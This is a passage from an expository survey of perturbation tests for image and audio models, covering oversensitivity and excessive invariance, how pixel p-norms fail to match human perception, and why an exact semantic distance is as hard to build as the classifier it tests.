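# Meaningful perturbations and semantic distances for images, audio and other continuous inputs

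## What a perturbation family and a semantic distance are

A perturbation test checks whether a machine-learning model responds to what its input means. An evaluator changes an input in a controlled way, runs the model on both versions, and compares how much the meaning changed with how much the output changed. This comparison is hard to make for photographs, sound recordings and sensor readings, because the model receives each one as a long list of numbers with no indication of which numbers carry the meaning.

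A model is given a photograph of a red traffic light and must say whether a car may go. An evaluator could dim the photograph slightly, shift it two pixels to the left, or darken the red lamp and light the green one. Only the last change should alter the model's answer. If the task were to report the position of the lit lamp to the pixel, the shift should alter the answer too.

Counting changed pixels puts these edits in the wrong order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, holds 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. Suppose each lamp covers 64 pixels. Switching from red to green then changes 64 red values and 64 green ones, less than 0.1% of the total, while dimming changes every number. Taking the size of each change into account does not help much. If dimming lowers every number by 10 and the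 switch changes 128 numbers by 220 each, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is still larger for the harmless dimming, at about 3,880, than for the switch, at about 2,490.

Researchers already run the lamp test on driving systems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to turn green lights red in 193 road scenes and red lights green in 95. They fed the edited images to a small planning model and held the car's past motion and intended route fixed. In the green-to-red example they show, the planned path changes from driving on to a full stop. Other edits went wrong, including a request for a stop sign that warped the street and deleted parked cars, and an added pedestrian who landed on the pavement, away from the car's path. In another case, a clear stop sign appeared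 but the planned path barely shortened. Gagvani and colleagues count this as a failure of their editing procedure, but it could as easily be a failure of the planner.

### Perturbation families

A perturbation set, S(x), is a set of changed versions of one input x. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, informally describe it as the examples that count as equivalent to x. The usual textbook set contains every input within a fixed norm distance of x. A norm distance, such as Euclidean distance, is computed from the differences between corresponding numbers in two inputs. A perturbation family is the rule that supplies such a set for every input. It is usually indexed by the type of change and its severity, which controls how strongly the change applies. For example, "dim by up to ten per cent" is one member of a dimming family.

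The informal description assumes that everything in the set means the same as x. It is safer to leave this assumption out of the definition, because it may fail at high severity and because some of the most useful families, such as lamp-switching, are designed to change the meaning.

In practice, a perturbation family has stated ranges. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, alter the exposure of physics diagrams and scenes by 0.45 to 0.65 of a photographic stop, where one stop doubles or halves the light. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which compares how people and models apply a newly learned name, uses eleven types of change and applies each one repeatedly to its own output. Each step should move the picture further from the original, but some changes eventually stop having any further effect. When the researchers checked 100 heavily altered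 images by hand, they judged 18 to be noise or otherwise unusable.

Some changes, such as those in a room's appearance when the lighting moves, have no convenient formula. For these, Wong and Kolter train a generative model on pairs of real photographs and make small moves in its latent space, the space of internal codes from which such a model produces images or sounds.

### The labelling oracle and two ways to fail

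Somebody has to decide which changed versions of an input keep the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) represent the source of correct answers as a labelling oracle, O, which assigns every possible input its true label, or a "garbage" mark when no label fits, such as for an illegible digit. No one has such a function, so a panel of people usually stands in for it. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a changed image counted as having a new label only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on that label.

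The oracle depends on the task, so a new question needs a new oracle. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added fog, rain and snow to 24 clear daytime driving photographs. Light fog doesn't change whether there is a traffic light ahead, but it can change whether the driver should turn on the headlights, which is the kind of question they put to six open vision-language models (systems that take pictures and text together). The models showed limited sensitivity to the weather. Gangisetty and colleagues computed the correct answers without a panel, applying fixed rules to the weather, lighting and object annotations that came with the driving datasets. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but any mistake in a rule becomes a mistake in the oracle.

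A change from x to x′ is label-preserving when O(x′) = O(x). *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls such a change a nuisance perturbation and any other change semantic. There are four possible outcomes for a model that answered the original correctly.

| | Model's output stays | Model's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays** | Correct response | Oversensitivity |
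| **Correct answer changes** | Excessive invariance | Correct response, if the new output is the new correct answer |

Most of the attention has gone to oversensitivity, and strong models still show it. Jung and colleagues gave each model up to fifteen randomly drawn exposure shifts per picture and counted the picture as flipped if the final answer changed. GPT-5.5 flipped on 9.6% of pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, although both answered more than 90% of the unaltered questions correctly. Two smaller open models flipped on 47.6% and 62.4%. A flip is a change from the model's own first answer, not from the oracle's, so it can occasionally correct a mistake. That seems to be less common, since the two open models were right on only about 30% of the flipped inputs. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had earlier found that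 shifts of a few pixels changed the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Excessive invariance is harder to notice because the model looks stable. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated it in the image classifiers of their day by swapping a picture's visible content without changing any of the classifier's 1,000 output probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers trained to withstand small changes still classified it as a 3.

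The failure has since appeared in vision-language models. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A small model, Qwen-3B, counted correctly on 138 of the originals. On the edited versions of those 138, it repeated the old number 131 times. Rewording the question made little difference, with 120 repeats out of 132. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the largest models, but the study's proposed cause, reliance on what animals normally look like, is not limited to small models.

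### Perceptual distance and semantic distance

A perceptual distance is a number meant to measure how different two inputs look or sound to people, regardless of the task. A semantic distance is meant to measure how much the inputs differ in the meaning relevant to a stated task. It may need only two values for a yes-or-no question, but it can vary gradually for a planner choosing how hard to brake.

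How different two photographs look doesn't determine their semantic distance. If fog covers the whole junction but leaves the red lamp visible, the photographs look very different, but their semantic distance is zero for the question "may the car go?" If the lamp at a distant junction changes from red to green, most people would have to search for the difference between the photographs, even though the correct answers are opposite.

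Psychologists have standard tasks for measuring perceptual distance. In a two-alternative forced choice, a person sees a reference and two altered versions and says which is closer to the reference. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change an observer reliably detects, and experimenters look for it by asking whether two items are the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, ran both kinds of test on small image patches. People took about three seconds over each forced choice. In the same-or-different test, they saw each patch for one second, with a quarter of a second between patches. Viewers aren't told what the picture is for in either test, so their answers alone cannot yield a semantic distance.

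Pixel-level similarity can fail to predict even people's judgements about a whole scene. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people said whether a computer-generated scene was the same as an original. Pixel-level similarity had almost the same spread for the pairs they called "same" as for the pairs they called "different", but DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements, did predict their answers. Because they were judging entire scenes, this result doesn't show that DreamSim would register one switched lamp.

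Other papers use "semantic" in different senses. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) uses "semantic similarity" for pictures with similar content and "perceptual similarity" for the same content with noise or distortion added. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measures semantic distance between categories, using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents things internally. The last layer of an image classifier holds one such list per category, with related categories close together, and the study combines the layouts of ten classifiers. The resulting distance can place buses near lorries, but it doesn't capture details within a scene, such as the state of the traffic light in front of a bus.

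Work outside AI evaluation also supports tying the distance to a task. In *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) surveyed measures of success for communication systems that aim to deliver meaning rather than exact bits. They concluded that no single measure is enough, because success depends on whether the receiver's task is to reconstruct the image, classify it or answer a question about it.

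### How text differs

A sentence is made of separate words, so an evaluator can swap one and judge whether the meaning held. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording questions, measures change in meaning separately from the amount of rewriting. A language model judged whether 313 pairs of texts still meant the same, while edit distance measured how much the wording had changed. The model judged the meaning unchanged for all formatting changes and for 74% of word-level changes. Some rewrites altered about half of the text and still read as the same question.

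Pixels and audio samples have no synonyms to look up. A red value of 187 has meaning only in combination with the values around it, and the same is true of each of the 16,000 samples in a second of speech at a common recording rate. The same arrangement of values can also appear brighter, larger or further to the left, with almost every number different. People can't judge all the possible changes one at a time, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, even a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with its roughly 12,000 numbers, is too large a space to cover. The evaluator therefore has to generate changes by rule.

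The norm of a continuous change is an obvious measure of its size and makes such changes much easier to search and to bound, but it does not measure how much the meaning changes. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, next to one where random noise of the same Euclidean size leaves the goldfinch perfectly recognisable. Text is arguably still the harder case. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) argues that text lacks a measure as obvious as the norm, and that word swaps can be combined in too many ways to manage. It gives two versions of a news item about a battery recall, each with five words replaced. Both have the same edit distance from the original, but only one changed a classifier's answer from technology to business.

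### What every evaluator has to choose

Anyone who builds such a test chooses what may change, how far it may change, and how to measure the change.

The set of allowed changes determines which failures a test can reveal. A test that only dims traffic lights can reveal oversensitivity, but a model that answers "stop" to every picture will get a perfect score. Switching which lamp is lit exposes that model, but a test made only of such switches cannot reveal a model that fails when a passing cloud changes the brightness.

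How far a perturbation can go depends partly on the oracle. If the picture is dimmed until no person can tell which lamp is lit, a changed answer is no longer a mistake. Shifts well short of that point may already not resemble ordinary use, which is why Jung and colleagues kept their exposure shifts to roughly half a stop. Someone comparing the two pictures side by side could probably see a half-stop shift, but it preserves the label because it doesn't change the answer to any question about forces or magnets.

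An evaluator measures changes in both the input and the output. For the input, the evaluator can use a norm distance, a perceptual distance, an approximate semantic distance or a panel's judgment. No perfect semantic distance is available, because building one would amount to solving the task. For the output, the result depends on the counting rule. GPT-5.5's 9.6% is the share of pictures for which at least one of up to fifteen exposure shifts changed the answer. If every picture received all fifteen shifts, the share of individual shifts that changed an answer could be anywhere from 0.64%, if only one shift changed the answer for each affected picture, to 9.6%, if all fifteen did.

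## Pixel distances compared with human perception

Most researchers who measure a change to an image with a norm distance use a p-norm. If an image holds d numbers and a change alters them by δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_d, the p-norm of the change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute differences, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest differences count for more, and the limit, called the ∞-norm, is the largest absolute difference. Researchers also use a "0-norm", which counts how many numbers changed, regardless of the size of each change.

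Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and change it in four ways.

| Change | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A 10 by 10 patch by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, shifted by one pixel | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

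The first three changes have the same Euclidean distance, although one is a barely perceptible brightening, one a faint square and one a bright speck. The brightening is a hundred times larger than the speck under the 1-norm and a hundred times smaller under the ∞-norm. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much weight to give a change spread over the whole picture relative to one concentrated in a single spot.

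The problem is worse for the stripes, because moving them by one pixel turns every black column white and every white column black. The Euclidean distance is then √10,000 = 100, the largest possible for an image of this size, though most people would see the same fine stripes before and after the move. A blank mid-grey card differs from the striped image by 0.5 at every pixel, which gives a distance of 50, half the distance between the striped image and its shifted copy.

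### Small norms and similar pictures

Much the same is true of ordinary photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examined whether a small norm is necessary or sufficient for two pictures to look alike. They showed that it isn't necessary, using two colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, a dog and a horse, that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Each animal looks the same as in the original, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the Euclidean distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. A test that allows only small norms excludes such changes.

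Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 people in total, to test whether a small norm is sufficient for perceptual similarity. Separate groups labelled original pictures, versions that misled only a classifier, and versions that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well. In each study, both altered sets were at about the same norm distance from the originals.

| Norm and size of change | Correct on originals | Correct when the change targeted only the classifier | Correct when it targeted people too |
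|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm, 6 (small photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ∞-norm, 0.1 (small photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People identified one set of altered digits with 97% accuracy and another with 3%, although both sets were almost the same distance from their originals, so that distance can't determine whether people still recognise a digit. The results for photographs are harder to apply to current tests. The pictures were thumbnails, and a change of 0.1 is about 25 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while many tests now allow a change of at most 8. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their measure was also coarse, because people can notice changes much smaller than those that make them label a picture differently.

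### When people first notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the just noticeable difference directly. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 values from 0 to 255. For each photograph they prepared ten directions of change. Eight moved a fixed set of values by equal steps: a single value, 288 values, a central square of 101 by 101 pixels or the whole picture, with variations in colour and position. The other two were patterns computed to mislead a classifier.

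Participants saw the original picture and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, stopping when the picture first looked different. They could step back to the original. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who stopped between steps 18 and 22 on all four checks.

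The claim being tested was that, for some p, people notice a change to a picture exactly when the change's p-norm passes a threshold. The threshold may differ from picture to picture, but for any one picture it must be the same in every direction. The claim has three testable implications.

First, all the just noticeable versions of a picture should lie at the same distance from it. The 1-norm failed this test on the panda. Its median when people first noticed a change was 8,928 for 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581 for one of the patterns that mislead classifiers, about 120 times as much. The 2-norm failed on the macaw, with medians of 1,049 and 4,402, and the ∞-norm failed on the cat, with medians of 35 and 12. The 0-norm also fails, because it stays constant as a change to a fixed set of values gets stronger, while people start to notice the change at some strength.

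The second implication covers every other p. If a change moves s values by a steps each, its p-norm is a × s^(1/p), so two changes to equally many values should become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. In the cat picture, Sen and colleagues changed either 288 scattered red values or 288 red values around the eyes. The median threshold was 62 steps for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes. This result rules out the p-norms and any other formula that uses only the sizes of the changes, because such a formula gives both pictures the same distance at the same step. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the related point that norms weigh all pixels equally, although removing a few that form an edge can change what a person sees.

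Third, people should notice a change at fewer steps when it affects more values. This mostly held, but in the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at a median of 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

Of the measures tested, the 3-norm varied least across the just noticeable pictures. Two of the cat thresholds help show why. People noticed a change to a 288-value patch at 35 steps and a change to the 30,603-value central square at 12. The 2-norm gives too much weight to the number of values, so it puts the square 3.5 times as far from the original as the patch. The ∞-norm ignores the number of values and puts the patch 2.9 times as far away as the square. The 3-norm distances are about 231 for the patch and 375 for the square, a ratio of 1.6.

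Pixel distances still fit human perception poorly. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) divided the largest just noticeable distance for each picture by the smallest in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, the conference version of the study. A perfect measure should give a ratio of 1. Using each direction's first-quartile threshold, they got ratios from 5.7 to 20.3 for the 3-norm and from 45.9 to 163 for the 2-norm. On the panda picture, the ∞-norm did slightly better than the 3-norm.

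Because of these mismatches, a test with the common fixed limit of 8 levels per value allows changes that people can see and excludes changes that fool the model but that people can't see. People noticed one change to the panda, which misled a classifier, at 4 levels. They didn't notice the change to the cat's central patch until 35 levels, although a classifier was already calling the cat a lynx at 20.

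Three photographs are enough to refute a claim about every picture and every direction, but too few to establish 3 as the best value of p. Participants also knew that a change was coming and could compare the changed image with the original, so a casual viewer's thresholds would probably be higher. People gave up without noticing anything in 13.2% of the responses, mostly when only one value changed, and the comparison that favoured the 3-norm excluded those responses. Even a norm that fitted these thresholds perfectly would measure only perceptual distance.

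A more recent study also found that some changes are easier to see than others under the same pixel limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 pictures and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. All 40 had been altered, using four methods that could change each value by at most 16 levels. People picked 84% of the pictures from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick half, these percentages compare how visible the changes were but don't measure how often people would notice them unprompted.

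### Why random changes miss the ones that matter

Testing random changes is much less informative than it sounds when an image has many values. An evaluator might do this to avoid hand-picking directions, drawing thousands of random changes and recording how large they can get before people's answers change.

Suppose the evaluator adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each of d values. The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squares that average s² each, so the length is close to s√d. The relative scatter shrinks as d grows, so with many values nearly every sample has almost the same length. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical length of 11.3 for 128 values and s = 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Noise of length 30 in such an image, on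 a scale of 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels out of 255.

A random direction is also almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, such as the change that turns a traffic light from red to green. The component of a random change along that direction averages zero and is typically about 1/√d of the change's length, or a quarter of one per cent. Random noise of length 30 therefore typically moves the picture only about 0.08 towards or away from the green light, while a deliberately chosen change of the same length could move it the full 30 towards green. If a hundred mutually perpendicular directions mattered, only about 2.6% of the noise's length would lie along all of them combined. Drawing more samples barely helps, because even in the small grey image with 10,000 pixels, fewer than one random direction in 10²² has at least a tenth of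 its length along a given direction.

A picture can therefore be stable under every random change tried on it and still be close to a picture with a different meaning. Suppose that the boundary between two categories is flat, and that noise of length 30 crosses it 1% of the time. The boundary must then lie 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of only 0.18. Real boundaries curve, so this figure cannot be used to predict how people respond. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, will classify some close neighbours differently if ordinary noise ever makes it err. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do this at small distances.

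### Nearby pictures that people put in another category

The experiment in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The largest possible Euclidean distance between two such images is about 388. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

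Random changes up to length 30 had almost no effect. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports an error rate of 13.4% with the changes and 11.6% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. For comparison, the median distance between two natural photographs in the set was about 132.

When a computer chose changes of the same length to make people report any category other than the original, they did so about 90% of the time. When it aimed for a particular category, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The computer had no data on people's responses and chose the changes using image classifiers trained to withstand small changes. Changes chosen using an ordinary classifier barely affected people's reports. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the change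 limited to the same length, had no effect.

The result also held for photographs from outside the original collection, where people named the prescribed category 51% to 55% of the time. Longer viewing didn't remove the effect. At length 20, people's answers changed about as often after 800 milliseconds as after 200.

The nine-way choice makes the effect easier to obtain, since a person who sees a dog with a hint of feathers can't answer "a dog with something odd about it". In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers controlled the answer options and the choice of images, and agreement between people and networks on earlier kinds of misleading images fell to near chance. Gaziv and colleagues pushed each starting picture towards all eight other categories, so a general loss of clarity can't explain why people so often chose the intended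 one. They don't claim that every picture has a neighbour in every category. A follow-up, *L-WISE* (2024), used small changes to strengthen the correct category for people learning to tell difficult images apart. It left open whether such changes bring out features already present or add new ones.

### What remains of a safe radius

Many tests assume a safe radius, a distance within which every change preserves the label, so that any change in a model's answer is a mistake. Based on random noise, the radius for these photographs would be 30 or more, but the chosen changes show that most people's answers can change at much smaller distances. The noise experiment measured what happens at a typical point at a given distance, whereas a safe radius must hold for every point within it. A model that changes its answer inside the assumed radius may therefore be agreeing with people, and one that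 keeps its answer may be showing excessive invariance.

On the project's web page, Gaziv and Lee (2023) describe changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3 as typical in tests of models. In their experiment, even the most effective changes had to reach a length of about 9 before people had a 10% chance of naming the prescribed category. A limit of 3 therefore looks fairly safe for telling a dog from a bird. The popular limit of 8/255 per value looks less safe, since it allows a length of up to 12.2 in an image of this size.

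There is also weak evidence that changes within 8/255 may affect what people see in an image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that a lecture audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. But Fort had selected these two pictures for display, and the audience had to choose from a short list.

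The radius may be smaller still for finer judgements. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With no time limit and changes of 2 to 16 levels, people favoured the copy that a network also rated as more cat-like. The bias was only a few percentage points, but reliable across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, and it grew with the maximum change allowed. People could show this bias without mistaking a dog for a cat, so such a change preserves the label if the task is to name the animal, but not quite if the task is to rate how cat-like the picture is. Any radius therefore needs a stated task and a panel that has judged deliberately chosen changes as well as random ones.

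### Why evaluators still use norms

Norms are still the standard way to limit perturbations, for good reasons. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls them convenient to implement and to study mathematically, but also shows that several of them place some images of different digits closer together than noisy copies of the same digit. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, note that a search for a model's mistakes may need thousands of distance calculations. A computer can do these almost instantly, but a panel of people could not judge each one.

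A norm is also exact, so one group can check another's work. Fort checked a published test of a defence he had co-written. The test was supposed to keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original, but its code measured the limit from the previous round's output, so over 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error by tracking the size of the changes, and the test's developers confirmed it. A dispute over whether the pictures still looked similar enough would have been much harder to settle.

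Norms also make it possible to prove that a model's answer won't change. Suppose a simple classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its values, and the absolute weights add up to 50. If no value may change by more than 0.03, the score can't move by more than 1.5. An image that clears the decision threshold by 2 therefore keeps its answer under every permitted change, including rare ones that random sampling would never find. Researchers carry such bounds through the layers of a neural network, and Salamati and colleagues describe training methods that use them to guarantee a constant answer around an input. No panel can give such a guarantee, but the proof covers only the model's output, and an oracle is still needed to determine whether the answer should stay the same.

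The choice of a particular norm often has a weaker justification. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on misleading images and found that 27 used p-norms, about half of those because other papers had. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the ∞-norm to the idea that a digital device can't register changes below its own precision. It calls this reasonable but arbitrary, since people also respond to how many pixels change. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) shows that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, depends only on the 2-norm of the change once the image size is fixed, so it would rate the shifted stripes as badly as the Euclidean distance does.

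Researchers still routinely use norm limits in 2026. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies the 2-norm and the ∞-norm to a model that reads medical scans, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares less common values of p. Some evaluators now add a second measurement. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) limits changes to 8/255 and also reports a learned perceptual distance, which averages 0.067 for its altered pictures and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits the 1-norm, which permits a few very large changes. Adding a cap of 4/255 per value reduced the median learned distance by about 68%, while the share of pictures that fooled the classifier fell only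 from 89% to 86%. A second norm can apparently remove much of the visible change while the attack still succeeds almost as often.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether models that pass norm tests also sort pictures as people do. They took four image classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255 and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because when two classifiers disagree over two options, exactly one matches the person, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other norm-trained classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual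 participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

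## Why an exact semantic distance is as hard to build as the classifier it tests

Tramèr and colleagues showed that anyone who had a perfect distance for a classification task could already solve the task without mistakes. Replacing norms, which fit human judgement poorly, with a perfect distance is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### The alignment condition

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for every input x, every x₁ with the same label as x and every x₂ with a different label,

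dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

In the traffic-light task, a red light photographed at noon would have to be closer to a red light in a snowstorm at night than to the same junction a second later, after the light had turned green.

Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The published proof uses limits of sequences, but a shorter argument is enough. Handwritten digits serve as the example task.

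1. Keep one correctly labelled image of each digit, ten references in all.
2. Take a new image q, and suppose that it shows a 7.
3. The reference 7 has the same label as q, and the other nine references have different labels.
4. By the alignment condition, with q in the place of x, the reference 7 is closer to q than any of the other nine.
5. The same argument works for every digit, so the nearest reference always has the correct label.

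Ten distance calculations are therefore enough to classify any digit. The references needn't be good examples. A barely legible 7 would do, because the condition covers every 7.

Conversely, given a classifier f that always agrees with the oracle, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because 0 is less than 1. But it is useless for testing, since an evaluator who had f could compare the model's answers with f's directly.

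The lemma applies only to a distance that is right for every possible input, and it does not show how hard the task itself is. An approximate distance can still be useful if it rarely fails on the changes in the test. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by using a narrow family of perturbations. If the perturbations only switch lamps, the person who designed them knows the label of every version in advance.

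The proof also suggests that we can quickly check any proposed distance by labeling some images according to their nearest reference and counting the mistakes. Every mistake violates the alignment condition. A perfect score proves little, though, because other references might have produced errors.

### How much the condition demands

Ordinary distance fails the condition even on a task as simple as labeling the numbers between −1 and 1, excluding zero, by their sign. The number 0.1 is 0.2 away from −0.1, which has the opposite label, but 0.8 away from 0.9, which has the same label.

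Gradually stretching the number line cannot fix this. Suppose a distance is the same in both directions, never gets shorter by a detour through a third point, and shrinks to zero as two numbers approach each other. Let s be the distance between 0.001 and −0.001. Alignment requires 0.9 to be within s of 0.001, and −0.9 to be within s of −0.001, so the distance between 0.9 and −0.9 is less than 3s. Replacing ±0.001 with numbers closer to zero makes s arbitrarily small, so the distance between 0.9 and −0.9 must be zero, even though their labels are opposite.

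An aligned distance of this kind therefore has to jump at the boundary between labels. Adding 3 to the ordinary distance whenever the signs differ works, but computing the result requires knowing the signs, which is the classification task itself. The same argument applies to images wherever a gradual series of pictures leads directly from one label to another.

### A neighbourhood that varies with the input

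Most perturbation tests need much less than alignment. The evaluator has to know only how far each tested input can change before its label does. Tramèr and colleagues define this limit as the size of the smallest change that produces a different valid label:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a valid label other than O(x) }

In the sign task, the limit on a safe change is the number's distance from zero. Any change smaller than 0.9 keeps the sign of 0.9, and any change smaller than 0.1 keeps the sign of 0.1. Ordinary distance works well here, provided that the radius varies with the input.

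A single radius can't work for all inputs, because some lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only a classifier that gives every input the same label has a minimum radius everywhere, so it requires a radius only around inputs that the data source produces.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) goes further and allows a larger region around inputs that lie far from differently labelled data. It proves that a classifier can give the same answer throughout every such region and still match the best possible accuracy. But the data determine these regions, so a region may include an image unlike any in the data, in which a person would see a different digit.

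Knowing the exact radius everywhere would come close to solving the task, although Lemma 4 doesn't show that safe neighbourhoods are hard to find. An evaluator could start from a labelled reference and move in steps, each shorter than the radius at the current point. No step could change the label, so every input reached would share the reference's label. In a task where every input has a valid label, such walks would cover the whole connected region around the reference.

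In practice, we can hope to find radii smaller than the true ones for the few thousand inputs in a test. The lemma does not rule this out, but such radii are hard to check because a panel can judge only a few of the directions in which an image can change.

### What goes wrong with a fixed radius

Suppose developers train a model to keep its answer under every change of norm up to ε. Let x₂ be the closest input to x with a different label, at distance ε\*(x). If the norm is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but lies farther from x than x₂ does.

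If ε is below ε\*(x), the training requirement doesn't cover x₁, so the model may misclassify it, which is oversensitivity. Raising ε to ε\*(x) or beyond puts x₂ inside the radius, where a model that meets the requirement must give it the label of x, which is excessive invariance. In the sign task, a radius of 0.05 around 0.1 allows a model to classify 0.9 as negative, while a radius of 0.3 forces it to classify −0.1 as positive.

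An evaluator who has to guess the radius should probably guess low. A radius that is too large forces the classifier to ignore some meaningful changes, whereas one that is too small only allows oversensitivity, which other training may still prevent.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label to show that a classifier can be perfectly stable and completely insensitive to meaning. In a less extreme example, a classifier has to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one with the same centre. Each point has 500 coordinates, and the classifier ignores ten of them when it measures the point's distance from the centre. It still scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points.

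An attacker can still move a point along the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it as inner. The attacker can also use those coordinates to push an inner point out to the larger sphere without changing the classifier's output. Label-preserving changes to inner points reveal no fault, and neither do moves from the outer sphere to the inner one. Whether a test finds the defect therefore depends on both the starting class and whether the change preserves the label.

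### The digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested the tradeoff on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only vision task on which researchers had trained models to withstand fairly large changes. Comparing these images pixel by pixel also makes some sense, since the digits are centred and almost entirely black and white.

To change a digit's label with a perturbation of small norm, the researchers searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing for slight rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. For the 0-norm, which counts changed pixels, they copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to turn one digit into the other. For the ∞-norm, they moved every pixel towards the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in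 an image editor that enforced the norm limit.

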